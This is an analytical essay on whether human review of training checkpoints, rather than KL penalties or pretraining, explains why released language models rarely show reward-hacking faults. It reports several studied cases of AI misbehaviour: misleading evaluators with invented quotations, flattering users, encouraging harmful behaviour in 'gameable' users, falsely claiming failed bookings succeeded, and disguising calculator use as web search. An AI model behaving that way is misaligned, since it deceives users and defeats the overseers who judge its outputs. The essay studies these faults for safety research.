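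Wald first estimated the probability q₀ that a plane survives a single hit. (This q₀ is unrelated to the q for checkpoints.) If each hit is equally dangerous, a share q₀ʲ of the planes that take j hits will return, so dividing the number that return with j hits by q₀ʲ gives the total number that took j hits. Wald assumed that enemy fire had caused all the losses, so these totals must add up to the 160 planes that were hit, which is 400 minus the 240 that were unscathed. They do when q₀ is about 0.85.

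Wald then compared each part's share of the hits with its share of the plane's surface. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but had only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If gunfire lands evenly across the surface, the missing engine hits must be on planes that didn't return. Wald estimated that a hit on the engines brings down a plane 39% of the time and a hit on the fuselage 5% of the time.

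The popular story that Wald told the military to put armour where the returning planes had no holes goes beyond the evidence. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armour in the memoranda. He did find a later note in which W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of Wald's wartime research group, confirmed that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald's methods allowed for the missing planes.

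Wald could do this because he knew how many planes had set out, and because he could assume or measure where the hits would fall. He suggested firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed. Without that knowledge, he pointed out, if no returning plane has a hit on some part, we can't tell whether the enemy never hits that part or every plane hit there is lost.

People who see only released models have the same problem, even if they know exactly what share of releases is degenerate. A share of 0.29% is equally consistent with a q of 5% and reviewers who catch 95% of degenerate checkpoints, or a q of 40% and reviewers who catch 99.6%.

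Assumptions about the reviewers can narrow the possibilities. *Gone with the Planes* (2022), an essay on Wald's work, treats his problem as one of partial identification, in which the data limit an unknown quantity to a range. Wald calculated such a range in another hypothetical example. He assumed only that a plane's chance of surviving each further hit was 80% to 90% of its chance of surviving the one before, and found from the data that its chance of surviving the first hit was between 84% and 97%.

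The same approach gives a much wider range for checkpoints. Suppose 1% of released checkpoints are degenerate, and reviewers wrongly discard 10% of sound checkpoints and catch somewhere between 80% and 99% of degenerate ones. From these figures, an outsider could conclude only that between about 4% and about 48% of checkpoints were degenerate before review.

### Faults that a reviewer is unlikely to see

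So far d has been a single number, but it depends on how often a checkpoint produces the fault. If a fault appears in a share p of outputs and a reviewer reads n outputs chosen at random, the probability that the reviewer comes across it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a reviewer who reads 200 outputs, which is a plausible amount for one person in a day or two.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 200 outputs | Outputs to read for a 95% chance | Faulty answers in a million |
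|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | About 30,000 | 100 |

A policy that has collapsed into gibberish is therefore very easy to catch, and a d of 95% may be too low for it. For a fault that appears in one output in 10,000, d is about 2%, so review removes very few of the checkpoints that have it. If 40% of checkpoints had such a fault and reviewers wrongly discarded none, 39.5% of the survivors would still have it.

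These figures assume a highly effective reviewer, who recognises the fault in any faulty output they read and discards the checkpoint over a single example. A reviewer who sees an exploit and likes it will not discard the checkpoint, however many outputs contain the exploit.

They also assume that the reviewer's prompts resemble those of real users. Mentions of goblins were unevenly spread across users. OpenAI reports that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. A reviewer who read 200 typical ChatGPT responses would have read about five from the Nerdy personality.

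Reading several answers to the same prompt can make matters worse. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces gibberish and the others never do. A reviewer who reads one answer to each of 200 prompts has a 2% chance of finding the fault, but one who reads ten answers to each of 20 prompts has only a 0.2% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by giving each query its own probability pᵢ of producing the bad behaviour. The probability of at least one bad output in n queries is then

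1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They argue that, in practice, much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test can easily miss.

### What heavy public use adds

Released models answer far more prompts than reviewers read. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At a billion answers a day, a fault that appears in one output in 10,000 would appear 100,000 times daily.

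Review can therefore hide a general collapse from the public, but it cannot explain an absence of rare exploits in heavy public use. A reviewer who reads 200 outputs would approve nearly all checkpoints with such exploits, so any such absence must have another cause.

In another invented example, without a safeguard, 20% of checkpoints produce gibberish in one output in 10, another 20% produce it in one output in 10,000, and the rest never do. Reviewers who read 200 outputs from each checkpoint discard almost all of the first group but very few of the second, so about a quarter of releases have the rare fault. An effective safeguard would cut each faulty group from 20% of checkpoints to 2.5%, leaving the rare fault in about 2.5% of releases. Ten independent releases that each produced many millions of answers without any gibberish would be about 13 times as likely with the safeguard as without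 it.

The survivorship argument can explain a clean record in heavy use by review alone only if nearly every checkpoint with a rare fault also has a common one. If every such checkpoint produced obvious gibberish in one output in 10, for example, reviewers who rejected checkpoints for the gibberish would remove the rare fault too. The two faults could occur together because one flaw in a reward model could cause both.

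A more serious difficulty is that a fault can appear in public without anyone reporting it. Suppose that one gibberish answer in a thousand leads to a public complaint. If 100 in every million answers are gibberish, a million answers would most likely produce no complaints, but a billion would produce about 100. An absence of complaints about a popular chatbot is therefore good evidence that gibberish is rare. It is much weaker evidence that fluent exploits are rare, because a user who reads a single answer may see nothing wrong with it.

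Developers can also search their deployed models for faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, but that doesn't establish that a reward model trained on human comparisons caused it.

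Calculator hacking appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. A reviewer who read 200 turns would have had about a 7% chance of seeing it, while a million turns would contain about 350 cases. Review would have been very unlikely to remove it, and it did reach the public. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the team identified in this traffic. That is some evidence that new faults of this sort are uncommon, but little evidence about how common gibberish is, because the study tracked disallowed content and misaligned actions.

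The same project could help review catch rarer faults. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then check far more answers than people could read. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's detection limit in these experiments was about one faulty message in 200,000. A developer who used such tests to discard checkpoints could catch many faults that appear once in 10,000 outputs. The absence of such faults in public use would then be weaker evidence for training safeguards than it is when people read 200 samples.

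Even then, the tests would miss some faults that appear in heavy use. OpenAI notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a million samples. The chance is a little under 10%, but a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures. The tests can also misjudge the rate of more common faults. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the rate they later measured. They concluded that most of the error appeared to come from mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed the test before release and exceeded the limit afterwards.

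## Checking which exploits human reviewers miss

Human review changes which faults remain as well as how many. Reviewers reject gibberish at a glance, but they may approve text that pleases or persuades them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 checkpoints produce gibberish, 20 flatter users and 60 are sound. Reviewers discard 95% of the checkpoints that produce gibberish, 20% of those that flatter and 10% of the sound ones. Of the 71 that remain, only 1 produces gibberish, but 16 flatter users, so the share that flatter has risen from 20% to 23%.

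### Summaries that copied the source

In an early example from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The policies mostly stopped composing summaries and instead copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

The team compared summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three labellers voting on each. The labellers preferred the trained policy's summary to one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the source, which involved no training, beat the trained policy on 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles.

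Copying has the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but the instructions didn't mention copying, so preferring copied sentences to a garbled paraphrase makes sense.

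It doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copying to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because this is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They admitted failing to detect and penalise the copying while collecting labels.

Whether the copying was a reward-model exploit depends on whose judgement counts. The labellers and the reward model agreed that the summaries were good, but the researchers wanted something else. The same labellers would have given the checkpoints high marks if they had reviewed them. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the people whose labels trained it.

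### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

Copying is easy to find once someone thinks to look for it, but a flaw in an argument or a program can be harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such flaws even harder to spot, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

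The 35 people who evaluated the arguments were experienced readers and had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task | What training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
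|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Score from a reward model built for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Score from a reward model built on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The figures for wrong outputs cover only the problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same problems.

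The evaluators' comments suggested how the outputs had misled them. After training, the models backed wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that sounded more convincing, and they contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

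These results make the earlier calculations about review look optimistic. A reviewer who reads 200 outputs has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one output in 100, but may not recognise it. The chance of noticing at least one falls to 69% if the reviewer accepts 41.0% of faulty outputs, and to 50% if the reviewer accepts 65.1%. Reading about three times as many outputs would make up for random lapses, but would not help with a kind of argument that convinces the reviewer every time.

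Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passages at all. When a policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it, the policy can raise its reward mainly by sounding persuasive. When Chandna et al. reran the training, the policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

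They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

The critics reran only the questions with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems in the programming task were also cut off, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld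 the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

The critique weakens the study as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading text, and so of q in the earlier calculation, the share of checkpoints that are faulty before review. It weakens the evidence about d, the share of faulty checkpoints that reviewers catch, much less. However strange the training was, the evaluators had the real passages in front of them and accepted most of the wrong answers that the trained models defended.

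### A policy that treats some users differently

Even a perceptive reviewer can't object to an answer the policy never gives them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can produce a policy that misbehaves only with certain users. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique above, which accepts that training on user feedback can create this problem.) They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

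In one scenario, the users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs or stealing. Only 2% of them were "gameable", meaning that they would give a good rating to an answer that encouraged the behaviour. The policy also saw notes on each user's history and character, as a chatbot with a memory feature would. Because the notes distinguished the two kinds of user, the policy learned to encourage the gameable users and give everyone else sensible advice, which earned the highest total reward.

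The paper prints two answers to the same message from Mateo, a chef who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the policy praised him for admitting the harm and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

A reviewer who read 200 conversations drawn at random from this scenario, notes included, would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one gameable user, so rarity alone would not hide this fault. But a reviewer who typed in their own questions, with no notes or with notes about a sensible person, could read thousands of answers and see nothing wrong. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity had the same weakness, and the policy trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse on them than the original model.

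The researchers also tried filtering the training data by having another language model reject conversations that looked harmful. In a scenario about booking tickets, the unfiltered policy had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped these false claims, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking. In a conversation about a film festival, for example, it suggested that watching so many subtitles could be tiring. Filtering training data influences the policy more than discarding finished checkpoints does, because the policy keeps learning from whatever the filter lets through. A developer who discards a checkpoint, changes the settings and trains again could produce a similar effect more slowly.

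These experiments used only simulated users and did not use standard RLHF with a reward model. The researchers point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answers, so it cannot tailor them to that annotator's weaknesses. The result therefore applies best to products that train on ratings from users whom the model can tell apart.

### The GPT-4o update

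OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the merits of what they say. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

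The update did well on the automated tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had found the update slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial seemed to like it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

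Accounts differ on how much the testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The *New York Times* published an investigation that November, which The Star also ran as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users in the trial had come back to that version more often.

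Human review removes a fault only if reviewers notice it and the company acts on it. On OpenAI's account both steps were weak, while on the newspaper's account the reviewers noticed the fault and the company overruled them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers because of results from automated tests and user trials. The episode is good evidence that a model can reach the public with a fault its reviewers had at least partly noticed, so it is poor evidence that people can't detect sycophancy.

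### How well people notice flattery

Later experiments measured how people react to sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a hypothetical dispute and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants who got sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality than other participants rated non-sycophantic ones. The group that got sycophantic answers also trusted the model more and was more willing to use it again.

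A reviewer at a company may judge such answers more coolly than the user does, because the answers do not concern the reviewer's own conduct. The hypothetical disputes came from a Reddit forum, where readers had already decided that the person asking was in the wrong. But Cheng and colleagues note that personal questions have no agreed right answer, so both developers and users find it hard to tell whether a particular reply is sycophantic.

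*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

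The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with the assistant and another 198 get its feedback on their emails, with each person assigned to one version. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the uninstructed one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone undetected. Participants also had little chance to catch factual errors, because the tasks involved opinions and emails rather than questions with right answers. Reviewers who judge a checkpoint by chatting with it about such things would have the same difficulty.

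Strong flattery is easier to spot. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asked people to evaluate answers about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants perceived more sycophancy as the level rose. They rated neutral and affirming answers higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the answers became openly sycophantic, because the AI seemed biased and too eager to please.

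This appears to conflict with the finding that people rate sycophantic answers more highly, but the two studies may have used different strengths of flattery. Cheng and colleagues set their sycophantic chatbot to endorse users' actions as often as commercial models do, whereas the top level of the 2026 scale was deliberately extreme. If that explains the difference, reviewers who judge by impression would reject the most blatantly sycophantic models and favour those that flatter just enough to please.

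### Choosing checkpoints by impression

A reviewer who picks a favourite checkpoint is optimising for their own impression, much as training optimises for the reward model's score. If that impression is the sum of a checkpoint's real quality and its superficial appeal, and the two vary independently and by the same amount among ten checkpoints, then the checkpoint that makes the best impression will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in both.

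Reviewers' choices depend more on appeal and less on quality when the checkpoints are of similar quality, as they may be late in a run. If quality varies half as much as appeal, the checkpoint reviewers prefer gains four times as much in appeal as in quality, measured on the same scale. Asking several reviewers helps if their tastes differ, because their quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct a weakness they share, such as a liking for agreement.

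Rejecting a bad checkpoint applies much less selection pressure than choosing the best one. If the reviewer in the first example discards only the worst of the ten, the average appeal of the other nine rises by about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for choosing the best. So it matters whether a company uses its reviewers to veto models or to rank them. In the newspaper's account of GPT-4o, the company used the user trial to rank models, and the team that tried to veto one had no authority to do so.

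Selection is still weak compared with training. Choosing one of ten checkpoints supplies at most 3.3 bits of information, and choosing one of a hundred supplies at most 6.6, whereas reinforcement learning may use scores from millions of texts to adjust a policy. Reviewers are unlikely to create an elaborate exploit through a few choices, but they can favour one that training has already produced. The effect can build up over successive versions if each starts from the previously chosen checkpoint or is trained on text that checkpoint generated.

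### What the cases imply for the KL penalty and pretraining

These cases weaken the claim that human review removes exploits, and they equally weaken the claim that training safeguards prevent them, because a fault that reached the reviewers had already got past those safeguards.

The copying summarisers are the clearest example, since Ziegler and colleagues trained them with the KL penalty on. The reference model already began 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and training raised this to 77.6%. If the increase were the same for every article, the logarithm in the penalty would be about 2.0 for those opening words. With β at 0.1, the deduction would be 0.2, or a fifth of a standard deviation in the reward model's scores. For Reddit posts, where the rate went from 1.3% to 28.3% and β was 0.03, the deduction would be about 0.09. The rest of the copied text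 would add to the deduction, but a language model that has begun to copy a sentence usually assigns the next word a high probability. By comparison, the complete nonsense in the first section's example incurred a deduction of 15.5.

A larger β would have discouraged copying, but it would also have discouraged every improvement that moved the policy equally far from the reference model. The penalty depends on how much more probable training has made a text, so it cannot be large for a text that was already fairly probable. Copied sentences, flattery and confident bad arguments are fluent and already fairly probable in a model that has learned from human writing, so pretraining offers little protection against them either.

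Earlier safety training also gave little protection in the experiments with simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost always behaved well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, the policy scored better on the standard tests but was not much less harmful to users.

The GPT-4o episode provides less evidence about the penalty because OpenAI doesn't mention one in its explanation. The company says a different safeguard, its main reward signal, limited sycophancy until the new signals diluted that signal's influence.

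The text was coherent in every one of these cases, so they are not evidence that review or the penalty fails to stop gibberish. Either could explain why gibberish is rare, but neither explanation extends to exploits in general.

### Whether sycophancy counts as an exploit

Whether exploits are rare in released models depends on what counts as an exploit. If sycophancy counts, exploits may be common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Naveed and Fain found that on one benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first.

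Not all of this should necessarily count, because someone who asks for encouragement and gets it has not obviously received a bad answer. People differ in how much support they want from a chatbot, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argues that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Reddit verdicts are also a rough standard, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

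More fundamentally, a sycophantic answer need not come from a reward model's error. A reward-model exploit, as defined at the start, must score highly with the reward model, and none of these surveys of released models measured that score. Some sycophancy may come from pretraining, since people also flatter one another in writing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues say it is somewhat unclear how much comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

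A sensible rule would be to count a sycophantic answer as an exploit when the reward model prefers it to another answer that informed readers with time to check judge to be better. This covers a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure, if the reward model favours giving way, but not a kind word that does the user no harm. The rule also requires stating who the readers are and how long they had. That would have settled the argument over the copied summaries, since the labellers would have called them good while the researchers would have called many of them exploits.

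Nobody yet knows how rare sycophantic exploits are, because measuring them would require access to the reward models that companies use. The public can observe only that sycophancy is common and gibberish is not. A developer who looks only for gibberish and reports that "reward hacking is rare" has measured the fault that reviewers are best at removing.

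## Separating human review from KL penalties and other safeguards

Human review is one of at least five things that could keep gibberish out of released models. The others are the KL penalty, the fluency that a policy inherits from pretraining, short training, and reward models that are accurate or recently trained enough to leave little to exploit. An experimenter can estimate the effect of each one by removing it, keeping the rest and reading the policy's outputs. A few teams have done something close to this, and some of them published the bad text that resulted.

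### What would happen without each safeguard

| Safeguard | What would happen if it alone were missing |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | The policy would move further from the reference model for the same amount of training. It would write gibberish if the reward model scored gibberish highly. |
| Pretrained starting point | The policy would write gibberish from the first step, and the KL penalty would hold it there. |
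| Short training | Output would improve, level off and then get worse as the run went on, unless the penalty halted the drift. |
| Better or refreshed reward models | Output would start to get worse earlier, and exploits that new labels would have corrected would persist. |
| Human choice of checkpoint | Training would produce the same policies as before, but the public would also see the bad ones. |

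Human selection of checkpoints is the only safeguard in the table that leaves training unchanged. If it is the main reason gibberish is rare, the checkpoints that developers discard should read much worse than the ones they keep, and the survivor formula gives the size of the difference. If the KL penalty is the main reason, gibberish should be rare in the discarded checkpoints too.

The effects of overlapping safeguards are hard to separate by removing one safeguard at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of runs would end in gibberish without any safeguard, and that the KL penalty and early stopping each independently prevent 90% of these failures. With both in place, 0.4% of runs fail. A team that removes only the penalty sees 4% of runs fail and may conclude that the penalty hardly matters, although the penalty alone would prevent 36 of every 40 failures. The team has to remove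 both safeguards to see the full effect.

### Samples from training without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty when they trained the policy that repeated "These These These". They printed two of its continuations for each of three unrelated passages, about a woman in love, a quarrel over someone's clothes, and a man who might not have been on an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations are essentially the same string of words. The policy that got a bonus for varied output mixed its words slightly more, but "Love this ride" appears in all six of its continuations. Both policies had an average score of about +8.0 from the sentiment classifier, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

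Any reviewer would reject this checkpoint, so a developer with careful reviewers and no KL penalty would not have published gibberish from this run. The same is true of a developer with a KL penalty and no reviewers.

The experiment is a demanding test of the penalty because the sentiment classifier rewarded neither grammar nor sense. A reward model trained on human comparisons has usually also learned something about readability, since people comparing summaries tend to reject unreadable ones. Removing the penalty from ordinary RLHF might therefore do less damage, or do it more slowly.

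Short training also limited how far these policies optimized the reward. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward any policy could get at a given distance from the reference model. After two million episodes, their policies fell well short of that estimate, and further training closed most of the gap. A developer who stops at two million episodes therefore gets a policy that has not fully optimized the reward, whatever the penalty.

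### How preference rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty instead of removing it. They trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different β, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

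The "pls halp" summaries quoted in the first section come from the far end of this series, from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) from the reference model. The team's summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence was at least 5.2 nats per token. As a geometric average, the policy was about 180 times as likely as the reference model to choose each token it wrote. When Ziegler and colleagues trained on human judgements of sentiment, they set a target of 10 nats for 24-token continuations, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model.

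Even at 250 nats, the summaries kept the rough gist of their posts, whereas the 2019 policy without a penalty lost all connection with its prompts. This could be because the summarisation policy's reward model was trained on human comparisons, because the policy still had a weak penalty, or both. The two experiments can't show which mattered more.

The series is good evidence that people notice this kind of failure. The labellers' choices made the curve fall, so they must have found the over-optimised summaries worse. The series also shows the danger of choosing checkpoints by reward-model score, since at its far end, policies with higher scores tended to be worse.

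In the same paper, the team tested whether people preferred whichever of two summaries was more probable under its supervised model. When the summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, labellers chose the more probable one no more than half the time. Probability under a model like the reference model is therefore a poor guide to the quality of such summaries. The penalty probably helps more by keeping the reward model's scores meaningful, as the team intended, than by favouring good summaries.

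### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Human labels are too expensive for drawing many such curves precisely, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

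The study set the KL penalty to zero in all its reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself, so most of the study shows what happens without one.

The gold score rose and then fell. The team measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that for reinforcement learning the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

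where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but β here already means the strength of the KL penalty.) The formula sets the score of the starting policy at zero. It can't be exactly right very close to the start, where it gives the curve an infinite slope.

Some simple calculus shows what the formula implies. The gold score peaks when d is exp(a/b − 1). If x is the distance travelled as a multiple of the distance to the peak, the gain in the gold score is

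x (1 − log x)

times the largest possible gain, whatever the values of a and b. A policy that has gone half as far as the peak has 85% of the largest gain. One that has gone 1.5 times as far has 89%, and one that has gone twice as far has 61%. At 2.7 times the distance, the gain has disappeared and the policy is no better than when it started.

The team also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the policy doesn't change at all. The starting model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For this method the formula is

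R(d) = d (a − b d)

with its own values of a and b. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the output about 6 nats from the starting policy, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it only about 10. The team settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the formula passed a real prediction.

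The paper prints one example, from a proxy with only 12 million parameters, that shows how output can get worse without becoming gibberish. The question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, the proxy picks "A sponge". With 100, it picks a fluent description of a tornado, and with 3,000, a definition of a bore hole. With 30,000, it picks an answer about potholes, which the gold model also scores slightly higher than the sponge. So even the gold model can be wrong, and the authors caution that single questions don't follow the average trend.

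A falling gold score therefore does not show that a policy has started producing incoherent text. On leogao's forum post summarising *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reader asked how the answers had changed as optimisation increased. The reply pointed to the paper's one example and said that the team hadn't done much qualitative analysis.

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for the shape of the curve in which the proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variance of quality is four times that of the noise, 80% of any increase in the score is a real gain in quality. The noise makes the proxy overestimate the gain, but true quality would keep rising, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall.

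The authors attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Such answers might be tiresome to read, but they aren't gibberish.

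### How a penalty and a person can leave the same checkpoint

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started. Gao and colleagues conclude that its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early.

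Suppose two developers start from the same model with the same reward model, and the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 36 nats. The first developer uses no KL penalty. According to the paper, KL divergence then grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so suppose it reaches 9 nats at step 3,000, 36 at step 6,000, 81 at step 9,000 and 144 at step 12,000. By the formula above, these checkpoints have 85%, 100%, 89% and 61% of the largest gain in gold score. A reviewer who reads samples from all four notices that the last is clearly worse and publishes the one from step 6,000 instead.

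The second developer sets β so that the policy settles at 36 nats, lets the run finish and publishes the result without reading any outputs. If the finding holds, the two published models have the same gold score. Someone who sees only these models can't tell which developer relied on a person and which on the penalty.

However, only the first developer discarded checkpoints that had gone too far. It discarded two, and its run would have lost all its gains by step 16,300.

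In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance and adjusted β automatically during training. β rose when the policy was further away than the target and fell when it was closer, changing by at most 2% at each update. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. This version of the penalty is even more like stopping a run, because a person who stopped each run at those distances would enforce much the same limit.

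The two published models could still differ. At the same distance, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than the runs without one, but no higher gold scores. The reward model would therefore overestimate the second developer's policy by more. An outsider with both scores could use this to tell the two developers apart, but the public normally has neither score.

One participant in the forum discussion found this surprising, since it implies that the two methods produce different policies that the gold model happens to score equally. The author who replied didn't have a great explanation, but guessed that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to cover the same distance and that the extra steps "do something weird". When another reader asked how far apart the two kinds of policy were, the team had no data available.

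The authors warn that the equivalence could also be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. In the discussion they said they had seen it in other environments but had some evidence that it failed at some settings, and they were less confident in it than in the paper's other results. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm they used, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the starting model. The policy was therefore still restrained without a KL penalty. This kind of restraint isn't always enough, since the 2019 policies that wrote gibberish had it too.

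Stopping early counts as human review only if a person decides to stop after reading the outputs. A developer can also stop at a fixed number of steps, as the InstructGPT team did. But developers may have chosen that number, or a standard value of β, because someone read outputs from runs that were longer or had a weaker KL penalty and disliked them. If so, rejecting those runs still affects the final model, even though nobody discarded anything in the latest project.

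### Better and fresher reward models

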